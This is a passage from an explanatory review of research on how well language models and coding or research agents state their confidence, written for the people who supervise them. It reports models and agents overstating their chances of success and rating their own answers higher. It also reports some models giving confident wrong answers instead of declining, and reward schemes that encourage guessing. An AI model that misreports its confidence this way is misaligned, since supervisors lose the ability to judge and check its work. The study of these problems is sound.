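People who saw the predictive values relied most on the detector's silence. Those who saw the hit and correct-rejection rates checked far more often, which left less time for tracking and gave them the lowest scores. Predictive values and the overall success rate led to similar total scores. The three descriptions did not significantly affect how people responded to alarms, how well they found threats or how much they said they trusted the detector.

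The hit and correct-rejection rates were probably harder to use because a supervisor also needs the base rate to calculate how likely an alarm is to be true, as in the earlier example of 2,000 runs. Participants did not know how common threats were, so they would have had to guess.

Du and colleagues treat the predictive value of silence as a target for behaviour. They reason that if silence is correct 92% of the time, people should leave 92% of silences unchecked. People who made the same compromise in the plant experiment lost points. Because people can't tell which 8% of silences hide a threat, the best policy is to check all of them or none, depending on what is lost by checking and by missing a threat. The experiment does show that the choice of figures changes how much people check, but it doesn't establish that the group closest to 92% checked the right amount.

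The equivalent figures for a coding agent are easy to confuse. "The agent expressed doubt before 87% of its failures" is a hit rate, while "When the agent expresses doubt, it fails 54% of the time" is a predictive value. The predictive value is more useful to a developer who has just read a message expressing doubt, but like any predictive value, it will fall if the team gives the agent easier tasks.

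### From alarm signals to sentences

The participants in these experiments knew unusually well how reliable their alarms were. In the plant experiment, they had practised on 100 containers with immediate feedback and had seen the alarm's exact error rates, which then stayed constant. A developer, by contrast, may not learn for weeks that an agent's fix was bad, and by then the agent may be running on a new model.

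An agent that chooses its own words is even harder to learn about, because "fairly sure", "reasonably confident" and "this should work" might each have a different error rate, while "danger" has only one. If an agent uses 40 phrasings across 200 reports, each phrase appears five times on average, which is too few to work out how often it is right. A company that restricted the agent to a few fixed phrases could publish a success rate for each one. Devin's green, yellow and red ratings already work more like a likelihood alarm than like freely worded reports. The laboratory results suggest linking each colour to a different action, such as accepting the work, running more tests or reading the code line by line. Without a separate action for yellow, developers will probably treat it as green or red.

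The failure rates in these experiments match coding agents better than cars. An agent doing difficult programming could realistically fail 30% of the time, which would be absurd for a car on a motorway. The findings on checking may transfer less well, because in the plant people could tell from one image whether the container was bad, while a developer who runs the tests can still miss a bug the tests don't cover. Manzey and colleagues leave open how conclusive the available evidence must be for people to check poor alarms rather than ignore them.

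The plant's green light is comparable to an agent's "I'm confident this works" because the light came with an explicit message that the container was fine. People usually accepted that message when it had a good record. An agent can also add reasons, such as a list of the files it changed and the tests it ran. None of these alarms came with reasons, so the experiments can't show whether a convincing explanation would make people more or less likely to check the work.

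## Tests of how well language models state their confidence in an answer

Researchers have to measure how often a language model is right when it reports being "80% sure", whereas they can set how often a laboratory alarm is right. Most use questions with known answers and record one answer and one confidence level for each. These tests don't measure how errors build up over a long task, but they show whether a model's confidence reports give any information about its mistakes.

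### Where a confidence score comes from

Suppose a developer asks a model which release of a library removed a function, and the model answers "version 3.2". The developer can ask how sure it is and get a number, such as 80%. The developer can also look for hedges, since "probably version 3.2" sounds less certain than "version 3.2". To score a hedge, researchers convert it to a number, often the average probability that human raters assign to it.

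Researchers can measure a language model's confidence using token probabilities. The model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for every candidate before it produces the next one. If the answer "3.2" had a probability of 0.7, researchers can use 0.7 as the model's confidence. In a variation called P(True), they show the model its answer, ask whether it is true and use the probability of the token "true".

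Software can also measure agreement by asking a model the same question ten times. If seven of the answers are "version 3.2", the confidence is 70%. With longer answers, the software first has to group those that mean the same thing.

A supervisor normally sees only the agent's hedges, plus a confidence number if somebody has asked for one. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, point out that commercial providers usually hide token probabilities and that generating repeated answers takes a lot of computing. A product could still measure agreement among repeated answers in the background and display the result. The extra computing may be worthwhile, because agreement performed best on average in their comparison. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that a measure based on token probabilities also separates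 right answers from wrong ones substantially better than stated confidence does.

### Early findings, 2022 to 2024

*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) traces research on language models' stated uncertainty back to 2022 and counts 53 relevant papers since then. In one of the first, *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained a model to state a probability for its answers. The probabilities tracked the model's accuracy well, according to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026). Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(True) the same year in *Language models (mostly) know what they know* (2022). *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) summarizes their result as showing that models can sometimes evaluate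 their own answers.

Tian and colleagues (2023) found that asking models further trained to follow instructions to state their confidence as a number gave better calibration than reading their token probabilities. Xiong and colleagues (2024) found that the numbers still tended to be too high, perhaps because models imitate the way people express confidence. Calibration tended to improve in more capable models, but it was unclear whether the overconfidence would disappear as models got better.

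### Stated percentages in 2025 and 2026

Overconfidence has not disappeared. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) tested five models on 10,000 reasoning problems. Their accuracy varied considerably, but most of their average confidence levels were above 90%. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* cites findings that small models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether their answers are right or wrong. Such reports are of little use to a supervisor because they are nearly as uniform as those of the flat agent in the ten-run example.

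Larger models vary widely in how well they state their confidence. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, and the models gave their confidence in each answer as a percentage. Some questions required exact arithmetic or picturing moving objects. Others asked for a particular word in a famous book, or for something a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

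A model that guessed among the four options and always reported 25% confidence would have a Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367, the same score as a model that always reported 100% confidence and was right 63% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best at 0.103. A human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, scored 0.105.

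The near-tie with the volunteer overstates how well the models judged their confidence, because the Brier score also rewards correct answers. The volunteer was right 70.5% of the time and would have scored 0.208 by reporting 70.5% confidence on every question. Judging each question separately roughly halved that score. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7% of the time and would have scored 0.143 by reporting that figure throughout, so its question-by-question reports improved its score by only 28%. A single volunteer is a weak baseline, but the comparison suggests that the best models owed much of their score to knowing more, rather than to a better sense of when they were wrong.

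Nearly all of Flash-Lite's confidence reports were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%, so they worked much like a binary alarm. Opus 4.6 used the whole range, and its answers were right more often when its confidence was higher. GPT-5's score improved from 0.141 at its low reasoning setting to 0.117 at the standard one, then worsened slightly to 0.121 at the high one.

These questions take seconds to answer, whereas an agent's supervisor would like to know in advance whether the agent can solve a hard problem. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. The model stated a probability for each and then attempted the 87 that remained after an audit. The AUROC was 0.714, almost the same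 as the graded agent's in the ten-run example. The selection probably made ranking harder, because it excluded conjectures the model thought it was unlikely to settle. A supervisor with time to follow only some of the attempts would do better choosing them by these probabilities than at random.

### Whether hedging words track anything

People rarely ask a model for its confidence as a percentage, so hedges are often the only confidence report they get, and sometimes the model doesn't hedge either. Ulmer and colleagues cite a *Columbia Journalism Review* test from March 2025 in which ChatGPT had to identify news articles from excerpts. It was wrong 67% of the time, hedged in 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer.

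Tao and colleagues tested whether language models hedge more when their answers are wrong. They collected human ratings of how confident thousands of sentences sounded, trained a small program to predict those ratings, and used it to score models' answers. In one condition the prompt contained only the question, and in another it also told the model to hedge when uncertain. The table shows AUROC on SimpleQA, a set of short but difficult factual questions.

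| | Hedges, no instruction | Hedges, with instruction | Stated number |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.49 |

Without the instruction to hedge, GPT-5's wording did not indicate whether its answer was right, but its numerical confidence reports did. With the instruction, Claude Sonnet 4 showed the reverse pattern, and its calibration error fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A team that switches models therefore can't assume that the same way of asking for confidence will still work best. Part of the improvement may come from the scoring, which counted a refusal to answer as zero confidence. The instruction could raise AUROC by producing more refusals, even if the remaining hedges were no more informative.

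An earlier study by Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) had found that prompting did not make hedges match the agreement between a model's repeated answers. Agreement differs from correctness, since a model can repeat the same wrong answer, but it is a fair test of whether the words reflect the model's own variability. Liu and Cohan (2026) made the test more forgiving in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* by letting hedges mean different things for different models. If sentences with "I think" agreed with 80% of a model's other answers on average, they took "I think" to mean 80% for that model, whatever it means to people. They then checked whether the value held elsewhere, using 13 models and 11 sets of questions.

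Within one set of questions, the values were off by 8 to 16 percentage points on average. When Liu and Cohan applied them to a different set, the error grew to between 12 and 29 points. GPT-5's error rose from 11 to 26 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose only from 8 to 12, but its hedges differed little from one another, which left less room for error. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* found that models' phrasing is generally consistent, but these results show that consistency on one kind of question need not extend to another. A company that publishes a success rate for each of its agent's fixed phrases would have to measure those rates separately for different kinds of work.

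Most models ranked their phrases in a similar order from one set to the next, but much of that stability came from sentences with no hedge. When Liu and Cohan left those sentences out, the average rank correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. Whether a model hedges seems to be more informative than which hedge it uses. A supervisor who treats "probably", "I think" and "it appears" as a single warning level may therefore lose little information.

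A model that uses confidence phrases consistently would still mislead readers if they understood those phrases differently. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared what the phrases mean to people with what they mean when models use them. For people, they combined published ratings of 115 phrases, averaging 336 ratings per phrase. For models, they found the values that best predicted whether an answer was correct. The table gives some of the results for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on science questions.

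| Phrase | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| sure | 83% | 84% |
| almost certain | 92% | 68% |
| I think | 63% | 71% |
| very likely | 85% | 36% |
| likely | 66% | 0% |

By these figures, a developer who reads "very likely" as 85% would skip a check on an answer that is probably wrong. However, the individual values are unreliable. Duan and colleagues fitted them to about 300 questions, so the values for rare phrases are based on few answers, and the value of zero for "likely" more plausibly reflects sparse data than what the model means by the word. Their broader finding, that models and people use these words somewhat differently, is better supported. When they scored GPT-4o's hedges on school mathematics problems using the meanings people give the words, the AUROC was 0.41, which is worse than guessing. Values fitted to the model raised it to about 0.6. The human values did better than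 guessing in seven of the eight combinations of model and question set.

Ulmer and colleagues found similar variety in five commercial models, with calibration errors of up to 44%. In some cases, words that strengthened or weakened a claim matched its correctness perfectly, but in others, answers with strengthening words were correct less often than answers with weakening words.

### More confidence in an answer labelled as the model's own

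A model's stated confidence also depends on whose answer it appears to be judging. In a chat, markers label each message as coming from the user or the assistant (the model). Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues put identical answers under each label and asked how confident the model was that they were correct. They tested six open-weight models, which anyone can download, on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects. They used all four options for each question, so the model had not chosen most of the answers labelled as its own.

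All six models were more confident in answers labelled as their own, by every method. The average gap was 16 percentage points with P(True), 18 with a stated percentage and 27 with a scale of words from "very low" to "very high". The paper's abstract gives the largest difference as "up to 26%". The gap for individual models ranged from 1.5 points for the larger Llama model with percentages to 46 for the larger Qwen model with words. GPT-5.2, a commercial model, had gaps of 8, 11 and 22 points with the three methods. If the models had mainly been flattering their users, they would have been less confident in answers labelled as their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest instead that a model treats having produced an answer as evidence that it is correct.

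A bias of this size could easily change a supervisor's decision. Suppose a developer checks any answer reported with less than 80% confidence. The developer would check an answer reported at 60%, but would accept it unchecked if a 26-point bias raised the report to 86%.

The remedy is to copy the model's answer into a user message before asking about confidence. This needs no retraining, and a coding tool could do it automatically. On average, it cut calibration error by 10 points when confidence was measured with P(True), 18 when the model gave a percentage and 26 when it used words.

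How much a supervisor would gain is less clear. Three of every four answers in the main test were wrong by design, so any method that lowered confidence in every answer would have improved calibration. Three further tests without answer options give some reassurance, since the gap reappeared, at 8 to 20 points on average, and the remedy again helped. But the researchers measured calibration and Brier scores instead of AUROC, and found no clear overall difference in how confidence shifted for correct and incorrect answers. If the remedy mostly lowers every report by the same amount, it helps a developer who compares each report with a fixed threshold, but not one who checks the least confident answers first.

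### How training creates the problem and can reduce it

Developers first train language models to predict the next token in a huge body of text, which rewards accurate probabilities. Further training, called post-training, then turns the model into an assistant. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared the same six models before and after post-training, using token probabilities on MMLU. The average calibration error rose from 6 points to 19 after post-training, and to 22 when the chat format was also used. Post-training also made the models more accurate, by 3.7 points, which is partly why developers accept the worse calibration.

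Language models learn to sound confident partly because of the software that scores their answers during training in place of human raters. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite work by Leng and colleagues (2025) showing that this software often gives confident answers higher scores, whether or not they are correct.

Another cause is the usual reward for reasoning problems, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average and admitting ignorance earns 0, so guessing is always the better strategy. The model's stated confidence doesn't affect the reward.

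Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward so that it does. Their model gives an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1, and earns

reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²,

where *c* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The first term rewards correctness and the second subtracts the Brier score for that answer. Suppose the answer has a 60% chance of being right:

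| Stated confidence | Penalty if right | Penalty if wrong | Average penalty | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The average reward is highest when the model states its actual chance of being right. If that chance is 60%, claiming certainty avoids any penalty when the answer is right, but the full penalty in the other 40% of cases outweighs that saving. The same holds for any chance *r* of being right, because the average reward for stating confidence *q* is *r*² − (*q* − *r*)², which is highest when *q* equals *r*.

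The average reward is then *r*², which grows with the chance of being right, so the model also earns the most by giving its most likely answer. A different scoring rule can easily remove this second incentive. With a logarithmic score, another standard way to reward honest probabilities, in place of the Brier term, an honest 50% answer would earn −0.19 on average. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0, so the model could learn to give the wrong answer. Damani and colleagues prove that the Brier version avoids this problem, as do similar scores with a bounded penalty.

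They tested the reward on a 7-billion-parameter model, using questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. In many cases they had removed one or both of the paragraphs the model needed. They trained another copy of the model with the ordinary reward for comparison.

| | Ordinary reward | With Brier term |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, trained task | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| ECE, trained task | 0.37 | 0.03 |
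| AUROC, trained task | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Accuracy, six other tasks | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| ECE, six other tasks | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| AUROC, six other tasks | 0.50 | 0.68 |

The ordinary copy scored as a model would if it claimed certainty every time. Adding the Brier term made the confidence reports informative with almost no loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar tasks the reports were much less well calibrated, but they could still be used to rank right answers above wrong ones almost as well as on familiar tasks. A team that gives such a model new kinds of work could therefore still use its reports to decide what to check first, but would need to collect some results before trusting the percentages.

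Training can also improve hedges. Tao and colleagues measured how much a small model's repeated answers agreed, then trained it on sentences whose hedges matched that agreement. On one set of questions, the AUROC of its unprompted wording rose from 0.50 to 0.73. On SimpleQA, it rose only from 0.48 to 0.58, even though the training questions came from that dataset.

### Guessing and declining to answer

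The most direct way for a model to report low confidence is to decline to answer. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often models answer wrongly instead of declining on a broad set of factual questions. Its "hallucination rate", given in *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals.

Current models differ widely on this measure. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. The firm's leaderboard lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at only 4%. Newer models don't necessarily guess less. Franzen (2026) notes in *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* that when Google announced Carbon in October, it had a higher rate than Argon, the previous flagship.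 Even so, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave Carbon, running with high reasoning effort, the best overall score on the test at the time. Reasoning effort also seems to affect the rate, since the leaderboard lists Carbon at 4% with medium effort.

The hallucination rate is the share of a model's failures that are wrong answers rather than refusals or partial answers. It is close to an alarm's miss rate, because a refusal or partial answer warns the user of a failure. By that standard, Astra gives no warning in 59% of its failures. The rate doesn't measure how often a model fails. Claude Fable 5.2 has the best net score on the test, 67, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It answers 79% of the questions correctly, which implies that it answers about 12% wrongly and has a hallucination rate of about 57%, nearly as high as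 Astra's. A model that answers few questions correctly can still have a low rate if it refuses most of the others. LFM3-1.7B, which has only 1.7 billion parameters, has one of the lowest rates, at 8%.

The rate also doesn't measure calibration, because its formula leaves out stated confidence. The flat agent in the ten-run example is perfectly calibrated, but its hallucination rate would be 100% because it never declines. A model that answers 37 of 100 questions with stated certainty, gets 30 of them right and declines the other 63 would have a hallucination rate of only 10% (7 of 70), although its stated confidence is 19 points too high on the questions it answers. A developer using this model would get many useful refusals but no indication of which of the 37 answers to check.

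## Tests of how well agents predict failure during long tasks

An agent that spends twenty minutes on a bug could report its confidence before it starts, after any step or when it hands in the fix. A supervisor who hears early that the run will probably fail can take over before the agent wastes work or does damage. By the end, the supervisor can only accept the result, check it or have the task redone. Researchers have therefore begun to measure confidence at several points in the same run and compare each report with the final outcome.

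### Forecasts by the agent doing the work

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, ran three experiments on coding tasks. In the first, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta estimated their probability of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks before attempting it. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most models' estimates distinguished the tasks they solved from those they failed better than chance. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and tended to distinguish these tasks better. The GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

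The second experiment attached money to the forecasts. Each model received nine offers of work in a row, which paid $1 for a correct program and cost $1 for a faulty one, and was told the result of every offer it accepted. The researchers chose tasks so that the model could solve about half, so accepting everything would earn nothing on average. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and roughly broke even. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cut its acceptances to about half by the fifth offer and made a profit, even though its ranking of the tasks had not improved. Turning down offers at random would also have earned nothing, so the profit must have come from an existing ranking ability that Sonnet had not been using. Experience of failure made some models more cautious, but all of them still predicted success on more than half the tasks.

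In the third experiment, agents tried to fix bugs in real software projects, using 499 tasks from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. Each agent could make up to 70 tool calls, which are single actions such as opening a file or running a test. After every call, the researchers asked the agent how likely it was to succeed in the end. They tested ten configurations of OpenAI and Claude models, including some models both with and without extended reasoning.

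All the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. Over the first few steps, the Sonnet models got better at ranking tasks they would solve above tasks they would fail, because their confidence rose quickly on the tasks they went on to solve. But their confidence also rose slowly on the tasks they went on to fail, and their ranking became worse than it had been at the start. A supervisor would therefore have learned most from a Sonnet agent's confidence soon after it began a task.

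Several Sonnet models became better again at ranking their runs when asked to reflect on the submitted fix. But only four of the ten configurations (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5.1 without reasoning) ended with significantly better discrimination than they had after the first step. Extended reasoning did not improve the forecasts, which surprised Barkan and colleagues.

### A second copy that reviews the work

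A developer could also ask a separate program to judge the agent's chances. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark whose tasks require changes to 107 lines in four files on average. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted the tasks, and a second copy of the same model estimated the chance of success at five points. The second copy saw only the task and the existing code at first, then the record of the work in progress, and finally the finished patch. It could read files but not run code.

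| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate, a quarter of the way | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Average estimate, halfway | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Average estimate, three-quarters of the way | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Average estimate, finished patch | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC halfway | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
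| AUROC, finished patch | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC, finished patch, told to find bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

The reviewers grew more doubtful mid-task on successful and failing runs alike. Their estimates of success fell during 71% of the GPT runs and 97% of the Claude runs, and the average estimates for successful and failing runs stayed within about five points of each other. Claude's estimates dropped slightly further on the runs that succeeded (46 points) than on those that failed (38 points). A developer who took over whenever the estimate dropped would have interrupted good runs as readily as bad ones.

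Gemini's reviewer did better halfway through, with an AUROC of 0.64. Since Gemini solved only 22 of the tasks, that figure is uncertain by about 0.14 in either direction. The other AUROC figures are similarly imprecise. For GPT, the 95% interval runs from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it. The averages suggest that the reviewers predicted failure better from the bare task than from the finished patch, but 100 tasks are too few to be sure.

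Kaddour and colleagues also tried telling the reviewer to look for bugs in the finished patch instead of asking whether it was correct. One patch that later failed added a missing identifier to a list of fields that a library catalogue should fetch. The ordinary reviewer thought the change was sensible and estimated an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer estimated 25%, because it noticed that another part of the program would still drop the field from its output.

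Across all three models, the share of failing patches that received an estimate of 70% or more fell from 72% to 45%. But for GPT, the new instruction lowered estimates almost equally on good patches (11 points) and bad ones (12 points), so the ranking did not improve. A simple statistical correction of the original estimates gave much better calibration, with an ECE of 0.01 instead of 0.30, but it would not have helped a developer choose which patches to check either.

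The instruction to hunt for bugs lowered Gemini's estimates by 18 points on failing patches and 5 on successful ones, and Claude's by 16 and 8. The larger drops on failing patches could be due to chance. The bug hunt cost $0.52 per patch and the ordinary review $0.23, so even a modest improvement, if real, would be cheap compared with a developer's time.

### Research agents and the last step

*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tracked confidence through long research tasks, in which an agent searches the web and reads pages to answer an obscure question. The study tested five open-weight models (Qwen3.5-27B, Qwen3.5-122B, GLM-4.7, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.6) on 646 questions from three benchmarks. Each model attempted every question eight times, with up to 80 tool calls per attempt, and stated its confidence at every step.

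At the last step, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well, with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, neither stated confidence nor any of four measures based on token probabilities averaged above 0.60. All were still below 0.70 when the task was 90% complete, and combining the measures did not help.

A supervisor could treat any confidence below 80% as a warning. Of the runs with a warning halfway through, 68% failed, compared with 62% of all runs and roughly 54% of the runs without a warning, as estimated from the published averages. That difference is so small that few supervisors would have good reason to treat the two groups differently. Of the runs with a warning at the end, 95% had failed, but these warnings caught only 46% of the failures. A threshold of 90% would have caught 76% of the failures, and 88% of its warnings would have been correct.

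The agents' confidence was far too high throughout the runs. Midway, they reported 77% confidence on average but succeeded 31% of the time. At the end they still reported 65%, so even the final reports were useful only for ranking runs.

Li and colleagues attribute the weak early reports to changes of direction. In one task, the agent had to identify a headmaster of the 1940s to 1960s who taught a future Nobel laureate and became an ambassador in the 1970s. The agent searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, then for headmasters of Nobel laureates, and finally combined the clues. Over these four searches, which it soon abandoned, its confidence fell from 70% to 55%. It then found a page on Francis L. Bartels, the right answer, and its confidence rose to 95%.

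Such changes were common on the benchmark that question came from. Software that looked for phrases like "let me try a different approach" found at least one change in 87% of runs, and an average of 8.5 per run. The researchers also compared confidence just before the last change with confidence five steps after it. With GLM-4.7, the AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.74 on hard questions, from 0.54 to 0.82 on medium ones and from 0.57 to 0.77 on easy ones, so differences in difficulty do not explain the pattern. But the later measurement is also closer to the end of the run, when the agent has more evidence anyway, so the change of direction may explain only part of the improvement. A supervisor also cannot use the last change as a cue, because nobody knows during the run whether another will follow.

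In the main experiment, agents stated how likely the next step was to find useful information, not how likely the final answer was to be correct. This wording could also have weakened the early reports. Li and colleagues tried two other wordings that asked about the final answer, using Qwen3.5-122B on two of the benchmarks, and reports were again weak early and strong at the end.

Early reports were more informative on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer. For the three models tested, the AUROC was 0.66 to 0.78 halfway through and 0.79 to 0.87 at the end. Agents changed direction about a quarter as often as on the headmaster benchmark. Li and colleagues suggest that commands leave lasting changes, such as new or altered files, which commit the agent to its earlier choices. If so, early reports are most informative in work where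 an early takeover can prevent the most damage.

A second model can also monitor an agent for signs of failure. In a small test, GLM-5.1 read GLM-4.7's research runs as they unfolded and looked for patterns such as repeated failed searches. Halfway through the runs, GLM-5.1's judgement predicted failure better than GLM-4.7's own confidence, with an AUROC of 0.68 compared with 0.56. By the end, GLM-4.7's confidence was the better predictor, at 0.93 compared with 0.81. Software that supports a supervisor could therefore rely on the second model's judgement earlier in a run and on the agent's stated confidence at the end, although this test covered only one agent and one benchmark.

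### Intervening midway or trying again

Li and colleagues also compared two ways of acting on the reports. One method interrupts the agent whenever its confidence drops below 80% and makes it reflect and plan again. The other lets the agent finish and, if its final confidence is below 90%, makes it start over with a note that its previous answer was probably wrong. For a similar number of steps, starting over gave more correct answers with both models tested, on all three research benchmarks.

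This agrees with the finding by Vasudev and colleagues that software interventions can spoil runs that would have succeeded. An agent that is about to change direction on its own gains little from an interruption. For people who supervise research agents, the result favours waiting for the final answer and its confidence report before deciding whether to step in.

It does not answer the question for human takeovers, though. The interrupted agent had only its own reflections to draw on, while a person might know which archive to search. Starting over is also easy in web research because reading pages changes nothing. A coding agent that has overwritten a customer's data cannot undo the damage by trying again, so its supervisor may have good reason to act on an early report that is only slightly better than guessing.

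### Why final reports worked in one study and failed in the other

Reports at the end of the task had an AUROC of 0.85 in the research study and between 0.51 and 0.58 in the study by Kaddour and colleagues. The gap is too large to be due to the small sample of coding tasks. But the two studies used different tasks and models, and took the reports from different places.

A research agent often has clear evidence of whether it has succeeded. It can check whether a biography of Bartels fits all the clues, and if it has searched 80 times without success, it has good reason for low confidence. A coding agent may lack such evidence, because a patch can look complete and still fail on a case that nobody considered.

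Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, provide evidence that how well a model's confidence predicts success depends on the task, even when the model and the question stay the same. They had five models judge whether their own completed runs had succeeded, and measured confidence with P(True). MiniMax-M3 scored highest on the general tool-use tasks, with an AUROC of 0.85. In simulated customer service, it scored 0.73 for a telecom company and 0.66 for both a shop and an airline. On the airline tasks, GPT-4o mini, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3.5-9B scored below 0.5, and gpt-oss-20b scored 0.55. There were only 50 airline tasks, so the individual figures are rough, but a team cannot assume that confidence reports that work for one kind of job will work for another.

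Final reports were informative on Terminal-Bench, so coding itself is not the obstacle. The agent giving those reports had typed the commands and seen their output. Kaddour and colleagues' reviewer had not done the work and could only read the patch, not run it, so it may have lacked the best evidence of failure.

*The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) lends this some support. The researchers tested a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on factual questions with and without web search, and on mathematics problems with and without the ability to run Python code. They compared its average confidence on questions it got wrong in every condition. After the model was trained to use search, this average rose from 88% to 95% on one set of questions and from 86% to 97% on another. After it was trained to use code, the average fell from 97% to between 87% and 89% on three sets of mathematics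 problems. The researchers suggest that search returns noisy text that inflates confidence, whereas running code gives definite feedback.

The difference may instead come from the subject matter, because the model used search only for facts and code only for mathematics. Reporting 87% confidence in a wrong answer also gives people little useful warning. The experiments by Barkan and colleagues count against a simple explanation based on who reports the confidence. Their agents judged their own coding work after many tool calls, yet most were not significantly better at distinguishing successes from failures at the end than at the start.

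Using a different model as the reviewer would not have removed the overconfidence, since every pairing overestimated success when Kaddour and colleagues swapped reviewers. GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher than another model's, but Gemini rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own. To separate the possible causes, researchers would need to question both the working agent and a read-only reviewer about the same runs, using the same models on several kinds of task.

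Newer models may do better, but there is little evidence of steady improvement. In the research study, the largest model, Kimi K2.6, had the best reports halfway through, with an AUROC of 0.67, but the order of the other four followed neither size nor success rate. The closed models in the agent studies all predate OpenAI's GPT-6.2. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, which is newer than those models, had an AUROC of 0.71 before it attempted the open conjectures in the test by Khaitan and colleagues. That is higher than the AUROC of any of Kaddour and colleagues' three models before starting, but the tasks are too different to treat the gap as progress.

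### Training an agent to forecast the outcome

If agents' early reports are poor, developers can try to train them. Xuan and colleagues rewarded search agents for accurate confidence in their final answers, which cut calibration error by up to 68% and raised AUROC by up to 17%. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, instead rewarded the confidence stated at every step according to how the whole run ended. In its live form, the training works as follows:

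1. The agent attempts the same task six times. At each step it writes an action and a number for its chance of eventually completing the task.
2. When an attempt ends, the software records *Y* = 1 for success or *Y* = 0 for failure, and applies that label to every step of the attempt.
3. Each step's confidence *c* earns 1 − (*c* − *Y*)². A report of 80% earns 0.96 if the attempt succeeds and 0.36 if it fails.
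4. The software compares each attempt's outcome, and the reward for each confidence report, with the average for the six attempts. It then adjusts the model to make above-average choices more likely.

The third step uses the Brier score, as Damani and colleagues did for single answers, but a report at the first step of a run has to account for everything that follows. In live training, Hathidara also added a small reward for keeping reports spread out, to stop them from collapsing to 0% or 100%. One version gave extra reward for reports near 50%. With the weights used, the report that earns the most reward is about 14% for a run that is certain to fail and 86% for one that is certain to succeed. This preserves the ranking of runs but makes the reports slightly misstate the chance of success.

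Hathidara first trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B, on recorded runs in three simulated settings: household chores (ALFWorld), text adventure games (TextWorld) and an online shop (WebShop). The table gives the AUROC over all steps.

| | ALFWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence before training | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Confidence after training | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
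| Step number and output length alone | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
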